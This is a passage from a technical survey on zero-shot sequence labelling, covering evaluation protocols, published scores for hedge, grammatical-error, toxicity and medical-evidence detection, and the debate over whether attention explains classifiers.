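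They tested CAM and five later methods with three types of network. For every combination of method, network and dataset, they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and kept the one that located objects best on the small labelled part. They drew each setting from its whole feasible range so that prior knowledge of which settings work well could not favour any method. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

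| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed blob in the centre of every image | 52.3 |
| CAM (2016) | 63.8 |
| Best later method | 64.0 |
| Network trained on the location labels | 75.7 |

The best later method gained only 0.2 points on average, and three of the five did worse than CAM. Part of the reason is that earlier papers often used a fixed threshold, such as 0.2. Some later methods give high scores to a larger area, so they draw larger boxes at a fixed threshold. When each method uses its own best threshold, the advantage mostly disappears. A shared threshold of 0.5 for word labels could mislead in the same way, since it suits some models better than others.

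The last row of the table comes from an ordinary network trained directly on the labelled images, which the other methods used only to choose settings. It beat CAM by 12 points. About two thirds of that lead comes from the bird dataset, where it scored 92.0 against CAM's 68.8. Choe and colleagues point out that every image there shows a bird, so even one labelled image per species gives the network 200 examples of what a bird looks like. On ImageNet the lead was under 3 points, and the network needed 8 to 10 labelled images per class to overtake CAM.

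The comparison was flawed because the network trained on all the location labels, leaving none for choosing its settings. In a longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a fifth of the labelled images to choose the settings, then trained the network on all of them. They also changed the metrics and stopped picking the point in training with the best location score, since these scores fluctuate early on and the peak may be noise. The network's lead over CAM shrank but remained large, at 72.3 against 64.5. None of the later methods beat CAM's average in the main comparison, although one gained 0.2 points when the researchers rescaled the maps differently.

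Choe and colleagues expect similar problems wherever researchers use full labels to choose settings for a model that is supposed to work without those labels. Zero-shot sequence labelling is one such case, but the effect may differ in size there. Objects are large, connected and often in the middle of a photograph, so a network can learn a lot about their location from a few examples, whereas grammatical errors are far more varied.

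### Replacing human labels with machine-made ones

The protocol from Choe and colleagues still needs 10,000 images with human-drawn boxes for ImageNet, and on two of the three datasets it scores each method at the threshold that works best on the test set. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object to both practices in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They replace the human boxes in the development set with boxes from existing programs and use those boxes to choose the model and its threshold.

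They tried three sources. Selective Search groups similar regions of an image and needs no training. CLIP is trained on images and their captions from the internet. A region proposal network learns from human-drawn boxes in other datasets. The table gives their results for CAM on the bird photographs, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn box enough.

| Boxes used to choose the model | Source of the threshold | Correct boxes |
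|---|---|---|
| Human | test set | 70.4% |
| Human | development set | 69.2% |
| Region proposal network | development set | 68.9% |
| CLIP | development set | 68.0% |
| Selective Search | test set | 61.2% |
| Selective Search | development set | 22.8% |
| None, only class labels | each image's own scores | 29.4% |

Choosing the threshold on the test set adds only 1.2 points here, though it adds 3.1 for one of the later methods. A single threshold gives a method little room to fit the test data, so this leak is much smaller than the one from using each text's word count.

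Rough labels were more useful for choosing a model than for setting a threshold. The boxes from Selective Search had an average intersection over union of only 0.40 with the human boxes. Tuning on them still led to a fairly good model, but the threshold was very bad. Tuning a word labeller with rough labels is likely to harm the threshold before it harms the choice of model.

The last row matters for zero-shot sequence labelling because researchers in that field often choose the final model by its sentence-level performance. On the bird images, Murtaza and colleagues found that CAM located objects best early in training, while classification kept improving long after that. If word scores behave the same way, choosing the best sentence classifier means choosing a worse word labeller. The automatic threshold also contributed to the low score in that row, so we can't tell how much of it is due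 to the choice of model.

The protocol still depends on human labels, since the region proposal network was trained on boxes that people drew. For words, a grammar checker or a large language model could supply similar labels. But a tool that marks errors well enough to tune a classifier should also be included in the comparison as a labeller.

### Evidence from text

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, ran a similar check on text classifiers trained on noisy labels, which come from sources that take little effort, such as keyword rules. Special training methods meant to limit the damage from wrong labels typically rely on a development set with correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

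Without correct development labels, none of the five approaches tested on eight datasets did noticeably better than the noisy labels themselves. Choosing settings with noisy development labels worked no better than choosing them at random. These labels have a different kind of noise from the machine-made boxes, which would explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. The noisy development labels came from the same rules as the training labels, so a model that copied the rules' mistakes scored well. The boxes came from separate programs, and there is no particular reason to expect their mistakes to match the model's.

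The special methods did work with correct development labels, and the benefit mostly levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or about 200 sentences for finding names. But the same labels were usually more useful as training data. COSINE, one of the best special methods, beat a model trained directly on the correct labels when there were fewer than five examples per class, but with 10 per class, direct training was better on three of the four text classification datasets.

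Finding names is the closest of these tasks to marking errors or hedges, because the model labels individual words. Direct training overtook COSINE with 50 sentences on one dataset of names but needed 400 on the other. Both are well below the 1,000 sentences Schmaltz used to tune one offset, and well below the size of the 2021 development sets. Zhu and colleagues also tried simply training on the noisy labels and then on the correct ones. Even with five correct examples per class, the special methods barely beat this approach.

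This may not hold for zero-shot sequence labelling, because the noisy labels for names were already word labels, while a sentence label doesn't identify which word is responsible. A few hundred sentences would probably be enough to learn the common hedges, but may not be enough for grammatical errors, because most misspellings in a new essay won't appear in those sentences.

### The case for using a few labels

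One could object that having no word labels at all is unrealistic, because anyone who tests a labeller has to mark some sentences and could mark a few more to tune it. Choe and colleagues accept this, so their protocol allows a fixed number of labelled images for tuning.

The reply is especially strong for hedges and errors because annotators only have to mark the positive sentences. To tune a threshold on a sample with the same mix as the hedging test data, they could mark 100 uncertain sentences and add about 530 factual ones, which need no marking. A hundred hedges would be enough to measure a recall of 70% to within about 9 points. Marking only the positive sentences saves less work on FCE, where a matching sample would have only about 50 correct sentences for every 100 with errors.

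If someone can get 100 sentences with marked words for tuning, they can also train on them. Allowing a few word labels changes the question from whether a method works without them to whether it makes the best use of the ones available. The strict setting, with no word labels even for tuning, still matters for someone who has a sentence classifier for a new task and wants to see which words it picks out before anyone has marked any.

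### A reporting protocol

The evidence from images and text suggests the following steps for a study of zero-shot sequence labelling:

1. Divide the data into a training set with sentence labels, a tuning set with word labels and a test set. Use the test set once, after making every choice.
2. State the label budget, meaning how many sentences in the tuning set have marked words. List every choice that depended on them and how many options each choice had, including attention heads, values of β and ways of merging fragments.
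3. Report a strict result with no word labels. This needs a label-free threshold, and settings fixed in advance or chosen by sentence-level performance.
4. Report a tuned result in which every method uses the same budget and gets a similar number of trials. Methods with a built-in boundary of 0.5 should get a tuned threshold too.
5. Tune separately for each metric, and include a threshold that marks every word.
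6. Train a model on the same word labels. A sensible version starts from the sentence classifier and continues training on the marked sentences, with its own settings chosen within the budget.
7. Repeat the comparison with several budgets, such as 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 sentences, and several random samples of each size.
8. Present any score that uses test labels, such as the annotators' word counts, as an upper limit.

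The marked sentences also have to follow the same annotation rules as the test set. On the movie reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß's supervised model matched whole passages less well than their self-training method, with an IoU-F1 of 0.144 against 0.203. They attribute this to the test annotations being more extensive than the training annotations.

The results from Schmaltz for single-word filters on FCE already cover much of this protocol:

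| Sentences with marked words | Use | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 44.98 |
| 0 | none, with extra minimum and maximum training | 46.62 |
| 1,000 | tuning one offset | 47.36 |
| 1,000 | training | not reported |
| about 30,900 | 28,700 for training and 2,200 for tuning | 58.70 |

The extra minimum and maximum training, which uses only sentence labels, achieved about two thirds of the gain from tuning on 1,000 marked sentences. Full word-level training scores more than 11 points higher than tuning the offset. Word-level training on the same 1,000 sentences would show how much of that improvement is possible with a small number of marked sentences.

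## What the methods have scored

The best methods trained only on sentence labels find hedge words almost as well as a model trained on word labels. But several published methods are worse at finding grammatical errors than a baseline that marks every word as an error.

In the first four tables, the 2018 rows come from Rei and Søgaard, the 2019 rows from Schmaltz, and the 2021 rows from Bujel and colleagues. Scores are percentages. "Minor settings" means that word labels influenced small choices, such as how to merge fragments into words.

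### Hedges

| Year | Method | Use of word labels | Token F1 | MAP | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Marking every word | none | 1.6 | – | – |
| 2021 | Random scores | none | 1.6 | 14.2 | – |
| 2018 | N-gram counts | none | 26.6 | 81.8 | – |
| 2018 | Gradients, plain LSTM | none | 12.9 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| 2018 | Gradients, LSTM with attention | none | 16.2 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
| 2018 | Soft attention, LSTM | none | 73.3 | 87.9 | 84.9 |
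| 2021 | LIME, RoBERTa | threshold | 57.1 | 78.4 | 86.7 |
| 2021 | Best attention head, RoBERTa | head and threshold | 25.6 | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| 2021 | Soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 8.5 | 20.0 | 86.3 |
| 2021 | Weighted soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 67.3 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| 2018 | LSTM trained on word labels | training | 79.1 | 96.5 | – |

Soft attention on the LSTM reached 93% of the F1 of an LSTM trained on word labels. A transformer trained on word labels would probably score higher than that LSTM. Weighted soft attention scored 90% and the supervised LSTM 96% on MAP, rescaled so that random scores get 0% and a perfect ranking gets 100%.

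F1 and MAP diverge most on this dataset. Five methods (the n-gram counts, both gradient methods, LIME and the attention head) have a MAP between 78% and 82%, but their F1 ranges from 13% to 57%. LIME's F1 is more than twice the attention head's, although LIME ranks the words slightly worse. The likely reason is the factual sentences, which make up 84% of the test set and don't count towards MAP. An attention head often singles out a word in these sentences, whereas LIME's scores can all stay near zero. The n-gram counts found 80% of the cues but marked about 4% of all words, five times too many. A stricter threshold would probably have helped them.

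The LSTM learned to detect hedging from biology papers, but it also picked out some hedges in other kinds of text. In Rei and Søgaard's examples, it marked "would appreciate if", "possible" and "what would be suitable?". These examples are too few to estimate how often it would fail outside biology.

### Grammatical errors

| Year | Method on FCE | Use of word labels | Token F1 | MAP | Sentence F1 |
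|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Marking everything | none | 26.4 | – | 80.9 |
| 2021 | Random scores | none | 23.2 | 34.0 | – |
| 2018 | N-gram counts | none | 24.6 | 37.8 | – |
| 2018 | Gradients, plain LSTM | none | 20.8 | 46.1 | 85.1 |
| 2018 | Gradients, LSTM with attention | none | 21.7 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| 2018 | Soft attention, LSTM | none | 28.3 | 47.8 | 85.1 |
| 2019 | Convolutional labeller, GloVe | none | 29.1 | – | 84.2 |
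| 2019 | Convolutional labeller, BERT | none | 37.4 | – | 86.4 |
| 2019 | Same, with single-word filters | none | 41.5 | – | 86.3 |
| 2021 | LIME, RoBERTa | threshold | 24.6 | 37.9 | 84.5 |
| 2021 | Best attention head, RoBERTa | head and threshold | 24.3 | 48.0 | 84.5 |
| 2021 | Soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 32.2 | 48.9 | 85.6 |
| 2021 | Weighted soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 33.3 | 53.9 | 85.6 |
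| 2018 | LSTM trained on word labels | training | 34.8 | 59.1 | – |
| 2019 | Single-word filters over BERT, trained on word labels | training | 44.3 | – | – |

The last F1 follows from the precision and recall that Schmaltz reports.

Five methods score below the 26.4% that marking every word would get. Two of them, the gradient methods, still rank errors much better than chance, so their low scores come mostly from the threshold. The n-gram counts and LIME rank errors only slightly better than chance, with a MAP about four points above that of random scores. The counts marked about 91% of all words, and those words were slightly less likely to be errors than the average word. The counts did much better on hedges, which are more repetitive than learners' errors. LIME ranks errors no better than the counts, even though it runs the classifier 5,000 times per sentence.

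Soft attention on the LSTM beats marking every word by only two points, and weighted soft attention does so by seven. Weighted soft attention's precision is 20.8%, so about four in five of the words it marks are not errors. It finds 85% of the errors, mainly because it marks so much of the text.

The supervised LSTM beats weighted soft attention by five points on MAP, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but by only 1.5 points on F1 (34.8% against 33.3%). A lower threshold would probably raise the LSTM's F1. It labels a word as an error only when that is the more probable label, so it marks only about 8% of the words, and the threshold that maximises F1 is usually well below 0.5 on data like this.

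Schmaltz's best model has an F1 of 41.5%, almost seven points above the supervised LSTM, without training on any word labels. Most of this advantage probably comes from BERT, since the convolutional labeller scores only 29.1% with GloVe vectors. A fairer comparison for the best model is the same network trained on word labels. Its F1 is only slightly higher, at 44.3%, but its precision is 75%, against 48% for Schmaltz's model.

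It's harder to say whether Schmaltz's method is better than weighted soft attention. Schmaltz used the large version of BERT and kept its weights fixed, while Bujel and colleagues trained the smaller version of RoBERTa, so the eight-point difference could come from either the labelling method or the underlying model. Schmaltz also doesn't report MAP.

Schmaltz's stricter rule compares each marked word with its closest match in the training data. It raised precision from 48% to 56% but lowered recall from 37% to 27%. The rule was more useful on unfamiliar text. With 2,000 correct news sentences added to the test set, the version with extra minimum and maximum training had a precision of 25%. Schmaltz then added 50,000 other correct news sentences to the stored examples and accepted a match only if it came from a sentence with an error. Precision rose to 65% without retraining, while recall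 fell from 29% to 18%.

Scores on BEA 2019 are lower. All of these results are from 2021, and Bujel and colleagues give no supervised score.

| Method on BEA 2019 | Use of word labels | Token F1 | MAP | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every word | none | 18.3 | – | – |
| Random scores | none | 16.7 | 27.0 | – |
| Soft attention, LSTM | none | 18.5 | 31.7 | 81.3 |
| LIME, RoBERTa | threshold | 2.1 | 31.4 | 83.7 |
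| Best attention head, RoBERTa | head and threshold | 19.7 | 40.6 | 83.7 |
| Soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 22.9 | 35.8 | 83.4 |
| Weighted soft attention, RoBERTa | minor settings | 24.4 | 41.1 | 83.7 |

Here, the LSTM that did so well on hedges scores the same as marking every word. The attention head ranks errors better than soft attention, with a MAP five points higher, but its F1 is lower. Weighted soft attention has the best F1 and MAP, although its MAP is only half a point above the attention head's.

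Rescaling MAP so that random scores get 0 and a perfect ranking gets 100 makes the datasets easier to compare. On this scale, weighted soft attention scores 90 on hedges, 30 on FCE and 19 on BEA 2019.

### Sentiment in tweets

| Method (all 2018) | Negative F1 | Negative MAP | Positive F1 | Positive MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 16.5 | 44.2 | 21.5 | 47.6 |
| Gradients, plain LSTM | 12.9 | 43.0 | 23.5 | 49.1 |
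| Gradients, LSTM with attention | 16.9 | 51.0 | 27.9 | 53.9 |
| Soft attention, LSTM | 19.2 | 54.4 | 30.5 | 56.5 |
| LSTM trained on word labels | 37.0 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 67.4 |

Only the method in the last row used word labels. Rei and Søgaard don't give base rates for this data, but the least precise methods had a precision of 8.3% for negative words and 13.4% for positive ones. If those methods did at least as well as marking words at random, marking every word would score at most about 15% and 24%, respectively. Soft attention scores above both limits. The limits are approximate because a method can do worse than random marking, as the n-gram counts did by a small margin on FCE.

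Soft attention reaches about half of the supervised F1 on negative words and 72% of it on positive words. Part of the gap probably comes from tweets whose overall label doesn't match the words in them. The classifier was also weak at labeling whole tweets, especially negative ones, with an F1 of 56% compared with 71% for positive ones. Rei and Søgaard point to the annotations, many of which depend on context and outside knowledge, as in the tweet about the Super Bowl.

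### Sentence accuracy is a poor guide

Classifiers that label sentences equally well can differ greatly at finding words. On the hedging data, RoBERTa with soft attention had a sentence F1 of 86% and a token F1 of 8%, while the weighted version had 87% and 67%. The method for scoring words matters as much as the network. Rei and Søgaard's LSTM with attention had a token F1 of 16% when they labelled words by its gradients and 73% when they used its attention scores.

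On FCE, sentence F1 hardly distinguishes the models. Labelling every sentence as incorrect scores 80.9%, and all the trained classifiers score between 84% and 87%. Schmaltz points out that one LSTM trained on both sentence and word labels has the same sentence F1, about 86%, as the convolutional labeller with BERT and wider filters. The LSTM's F0.5 for words is 52%, while the convolutional labeller's is 30%.

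This is a problem for the strict version of the task, in which researchers can use only sentence-level performance to choose between models. A large drop in sentence F1 would be a warning sign, but researchers can learn almost nothing about word-level performance from a difference of a point or two.

### Whole reviews and essays

Bujel and colleagues tested methods on whole documents in 2023 and found that some did no better than chance. The next two tables include F-scores for marking every word, calculated from the precision of random scores. None of the methods was trained on word labels, but most used the share of annotated words in the dataset.

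| Method on movie reviews | Positive F1 | Positive MAP | Negative F1 | Negative MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every word | 7.2 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random scores | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Longformer's own attention | 5.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Weighted soft attention, Longformer | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Ranked soft attention, Longformer | 14.1 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| Compositional soft attention | 25.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

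Longformer's own attention ranks evidence worse than random scores do in both versions of the data, although the model classifies the reviews best, with a document F1 above 94%. Compositional soft attention is by far the best at finding evidence. It finds 41% to 46% of the words that annotators marked, and about one in five of the words it marks is correct. Its document F1 is the lowest, at 91% to 92%.

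| Method on essays | FCE F1 | FCE F0.5 | FCE MAP | BEA F1 | BEA F0.5 | BEA MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every word | 26.1 | 18.1 | – | 22.2 | 15.1 | – |
| Random scores | 12.1 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Longformer's own attention | 14.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Weighted soft attention, Longformer | 24.8 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Ranked soft attention, Longformer | 22.2 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
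| Compositional soft attention | 21.1 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 19.4 |

On the essays, no method scores as high on F1 as marking every word does. Bujel and colleagues compare their methods with random scores that mark only about a tenth of the words, a much easier baseline to beat. The two newer methods beat marking every word on F0.5. But their MAP, which measures how well they rank errors, is only two to four points above chance, so they give little information about where the errors are.

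This is expected, because the models learned to separate weak essays from strong ones, and errors are only one sign of a weak essay, along with limited vocabulary and simple sentences. In one weak essay, the annotators marked no errors in a sentence that begins "You said that it was a perfect evening out", but ranked soft attention gave "perfect" a score of 0.99. The word may well have helped the model recognise a weak essay.

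### Translation errors

Sentence labels can also be scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, describe a competition built on such scores, in which six systems took part. Each system received a sentence and its translation, rated the quality of the translation, and had to explain the rating by identifying the words that made the translation worse.

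A quality score could give a model more information about individual words than a yes-or-no label does. A translation with three wrong words should usually get a lower score than one with a single wrong word, so detecting all three helps the model predict the score. Detecting one is enough to predict a yes-or-no label. But a translation can also lose points for clumsy word order or a missing phrase, and it's less clear which words a model should mark for those.

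### Toxic language

In *MUTEX*, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) collected 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube, and had annotators mark the toxic words. About 54% of the texts contain toxic words. The paper compares a transformer trained on the marked words with two methods that need only a label for each whole text.

| Method | Labels used in training | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
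| XLM-RoBERTa with a layer that keeps spans consistent | toxic words | 60.0 |
| Select-then-classify model | whole texts | 53.8 |
| Attention weights | whole texts | 52.7 |

The select-then-classify model, a design Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes within about six points of the supervised model. The gap on hedges between the LSTM with soft attention and the LSTM trained on word labels is about the same.

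These scores need to be compared with the base rate, but the published statistics on it conflict. By one count, 28% of all tokens are inside toxic spans. Marking every word as toxic would then score about 44%, and the methods trained on whole texts would beat that baseline by nine or ten points and the supervised model by sixteen. But Arshad and colleagues also give an average toxic share of 60% in one place and say in another that most texts are below 30%. They give the average text length as seven to nine tokens in one passage and 102 in another. If the base rate is higher than 28%, all three methods could be close to the baseline.

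With smaller training sets, the supervised model had an F1 of 53.5% when trained on 2,868 texts with marked words and 54.2% with 5,737. The select-then-classify model, trained on whole-text labels, therefore did about as well as a model trained on a few thousand word-labelled texts. This saves a lot of annotation, which is particularly useful in a language with few existing resources. Toxic language may also suit these methods, since much of it consists of insults and swear words that recur across texts.

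### Evidence for medical codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, and a classifier that suggests codes is more useful if it also points to the supporting text. *MDACE* (2023) introduced the first public dataset for testing this, in which professional medical coders marked the passages in clinical records that justify each code. The task is harder than finding hedges because the records are long, there are many possible codes, and each code needs its own evidence.

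*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) used this dataset to compare methods that learn from marked evidence with methods that don't. Overlap with the coders' marks was fairly high, but the supervised approach was better at extracting exactly the passages they had marked. The study also found that the marked evidence partly overlaps with the official descriptions of the codes. Searching for words from a code's description would therefore find some of the evidence and make a good baseline for more complicated methods. The study recommends reporting false positives too, since a method that highlights half a record will overlap with most of the evidence.

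In more recent work, language models write out the evidence. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), a model trained on both whole documents and short passages produced evidence that shared at least one token with a human-marked passage 74.5% of the time. This test is lenient, since highlighting the whole record would score 100%. When the intersection over union had to exceed 0.5, the rate was 54.2%, up from 47.0% without the training on short passages. Another language model, GPT-5.1, also matched the generated evidence to the coders' evidence by meaning, which gave an F1 of 71.9%. This score penalises extra evidence, but it depends on GPT-5.1's judgment of what counts as a match.

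### ExpNet against existing attribution methods

Mihaila compared ExpNet, the small network that turns attention into word scores, with thirteen methods the paper describes as established. One is random marking, so twelve are attribution methods. Two of those, GAE and MGAE, have identical published F1, precision and recall on every task, so there may be only eleven different results.

The tests cover sentiment in movie review sentences (SST-2), ungrammatical sentences from the linguistics literature (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). For each test, ExpNet trained on word labels from the other two datasets.

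| Task | Test texts | Random marking F1 | Twelve methods F1 | ExpNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 436 | 0.258 | 0.133–0.350 | 0.398 |
| CoLA | 161 | 0.387 | 0.323–0.356 | 0.468 |
| HateXplain | 752 | 0.293 | 0.276–0.396 | 0.473 |

None of the twelve methods is reliable across tasks. GradCAM, which adapts a gradient method from image recognition, is the best of them on HateXplain and CoLA, although random marking appears to beat all twelve on CoLA. GradCAM also does worse than random marking on SST-2. LIME is among the best on SST-2 but slightly worse than random marking on HateXplain.

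That last result can't be right as it stands. The twelve methods marked nearly every word on CoLA, and random marking can't beat that on average. The gap is also too large to be due to chance. Mihaila may have computed the random score on different labels, or the published table may contain a mistake.

This also makes it harder to judge ExpNet on SST-2. If the random score is correct, annotators marked about 26% of the words as evidence, and a method that marked every word would score 0.41, slightly more than ExpNet. ExpNet marked nearly three times as many words as GAE, the best existing method on that task, with lower precision (0.285 against 0.391). But ExpNet also had the highest AUROC on SST-2, and AUROC doesn't depend on how many words a method marks, so its lead over the other methods is probably real.

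The HateXplain result is the most convincing because the test set is the largest, people marked the evidence words, and ExpNet beats the best existing method by 0.08. ExpNet also wasn't trained on any hate speech. For this test, it was trained on labels that a language model had produced for SST-2 and CoLA.

Another of Mihaila's experiments suggests why ExpNet can work on a task it hasn't seen. When the network used BERT's word vectors instead of its attention weights, F1 fell to 0.352 on SST-2, 0.334 on HateXplain and 0.198 on CoLA. A word's vector mostly describes its meaning, and different words matter for sentiment than for grammar. The attention patterns around important words may be more similar across tasks.

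ExpNet needs thousands of word-labelled texts, though none from the new task, so it isn't zero-shot in Rei and Søgaard's sense. The comparison doesn't test for false alarms in texts without evidence. Mihaila used only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, left out the neutral posts in HateXplain, and had ExpNet mark at least one word in every text. On data like CoNLL 2010, where most sentences contain no hedge, that last rule alone would make its precision very low.

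### Asking a language model to mark the words

The language model that produced ExpNet's training labels was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mihaila gave it a text and asked it to predict the label, highlight the words that justify that label and briefly explain its reasoning. This approach needs no classifier and no training on the task.

To choose the model, Mihaila first compared four on HateXplain, which already had human annotations. Mihaila then wrote and tested seven prompts for the other two tasks, using 30 hand-labelled examples for each.

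| Model | F1 on SST-2 | F1 on CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.60 | 0.37 |

These appear to be averages over texts. Adding up the counts from all the texts instead gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA. ExpNet scored 0.398 and 0.468 on its test sets for the same tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable because the examples differ, and picking the best of seven prompts on so few examples inflates the language model's score. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The three models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

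Mihaila's test labels may also be biased towards the language model's choices. According to the main text, two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified a subset of the language model's marks. People who start from existing marks tend to leave doubtful ones in place. Such a bias could also have raised ExpNet's scores on those two tasks, since part of its training data came from the same language model.

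The older datasets would be a harder test than CoLA, whose sentences are short and often break a single rule. FCE essays can have several errors in one sentence, and their labels follow conventions that a language model wouldn't predict, such as marking the word after a gap. Without instructions, a model might mark the word before the gap, or both neighbours, and lose points despite finding the error. A few examples in the prompt would probably fix this, but they contain word labels, which should count towards the label budget.

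A language model also has to copy the text exactly, or a program can't match its answer to the original words. In *From Documents to Spans*, over 98% of the generated evidence appeared word for word in the record, and most of the rest had corrected spellings or expanded abbreviations. Such changes hardly matter for medical codes, but in grammatical error detection, a model that writes "shuttle" when quoting "shutel" removes the error it was supposed to mark. Numbering the words and asking the model for the numbers avoids this problem.

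Running a current language model on FCE, BEA 2019 and CoNLL 2010 would cost little and would show whether sentence-trained classifiers are still competitive at labelling words. The main difficulty is that the model may have been trained on the annotations, since all three datasets have been public for years. A fair test would need newly annotated text.

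## What agreement with annotators shows about the model

Token F1 and MAP are enough for someone who only needs word labels and doesn't care how the classifier works, such as a user who wants to find hedges. But researchers also read these metrics as evidence about the classifier. For that purpose, the word scores must be faithful to what the classifier used, as well as plausible, meaning that they agree with human annotations. In 2021, Bujel and colleagues claimed only plausibility for their results.

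### Accurate scores that look wrong, and the reverse

IMDB film reviews sometimes include a rating such as "3 out of 10". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating. Suppose a hostile review contains both "a waste of time" and "3 out of 10", and annotators marked only the first phrase but the classifier used only the second. A faithful method gives its highest scores to the four words of the rating. If it marks only those words, its token F1 is 0. Its AP is at most 0.37, because the four annotated words can't rank higher than fifth to eighth. A method that wrongly points to "a waste of time" can score 1 on both metrics. Picking the method that agrees better with annotators would therefore mean picking the one that fails to show that the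 classifier relied on the rating.

A method can also fail in the opposite way, by highlighting sensible words the classifier didn't use. Rei and Søgaard's n-gram counts are an extreme case, since they ranked hedges better than gradient scores did without describing any classifier. ExpNet could fail similarly because Mihaila trained it to find words that people mark. If a classifier relied on ratings, ExpNet might still highlight "waste". Mihaila prefers plausibility because the usual tests of faithfulness have serious flaws, but agreement with people still doesn't test faithfulness.

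The two goals conflict most clearly when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a factual sentence uncertain because of the word "not", a faithful method has to give "not" a high score, which counts as a false alarm. Mihaila evaluates only texts that the classifier labels correctly. This avoids the conflict but leaves out the errors that a developer would most want to understand.

### The dispute over attention

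Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether changing a classifier's attention would change its prediction. In one negative film review, their LSTM put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that highlighting "waste" is misleading because highlighting "was" fits the prediction equally well.

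The arithmetic makes such alternatives easy to find. In these classifiers, the raw output is a weighted average,

*z* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v*ᵢ is the raw output the final layer would give for the *i*-th word's vector alone. Suppose that *v* is −5 for "waste", −4.8 for "was" and −3 for "movie". Weights of 0.8 on "waste" and 0.2 on "movie" give *z* = −4.6. Weights of 0.9 on "was" and 0.1 on "movie" give −4.62. Both correspond to a probability of 0.01. The weights only have to add up to 1 and produce roughly the same *z*, which leaves a lot of freedom in a review of 179 words, the average length in this dataset.

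But the swap only works if the vector for "was" indicates a hostile verdict by itself. The word "was" is neutral, so that information must have come from the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspect the same cause. They also compared attention with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the IMDB reviews, the correlation averaged 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

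They found an exception in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicated diabetes and moving attention away from them did change the prediction. The same is probably true of hedges, since one or two words determine the label.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so the weights can't be treated as a separate part and swapped at will. Jain and Wallace constructed new weights for one text at a time, and no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

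The first check was whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word the same attention weight lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. It is therefore unsurprising that changing the weights barely affects performance on the news articles.

They then trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. On IMDB, the copy classified reviews as well as the original, although its attention differed by 0.41, where the maximum is about 0.69. For a similar loss of accuracy, however, the weights moved much less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

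Their last test is the most relevant to word labelling. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and averages the words using fixed weights from another model. The table shows its F1 on four datasets.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
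| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copy with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Because the simple network has no context, the LSTM's weights can help it only if they fall on words that are informative by themselves. The copy's weights were much less useful on every dataset except anemia, where they had changed less. Attention therefore contained information about individual words, even though other weights could have produced the same predictions.

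The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist and warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation, while Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. Later work suggests that how easily alternative weights can be found depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the copying method did not produce different attention for question answering and natural language inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative attention was harder to find when the model also had to predict hidden words during training, which presumably keeps each vector closer to its own word.

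#### When attention is the only route

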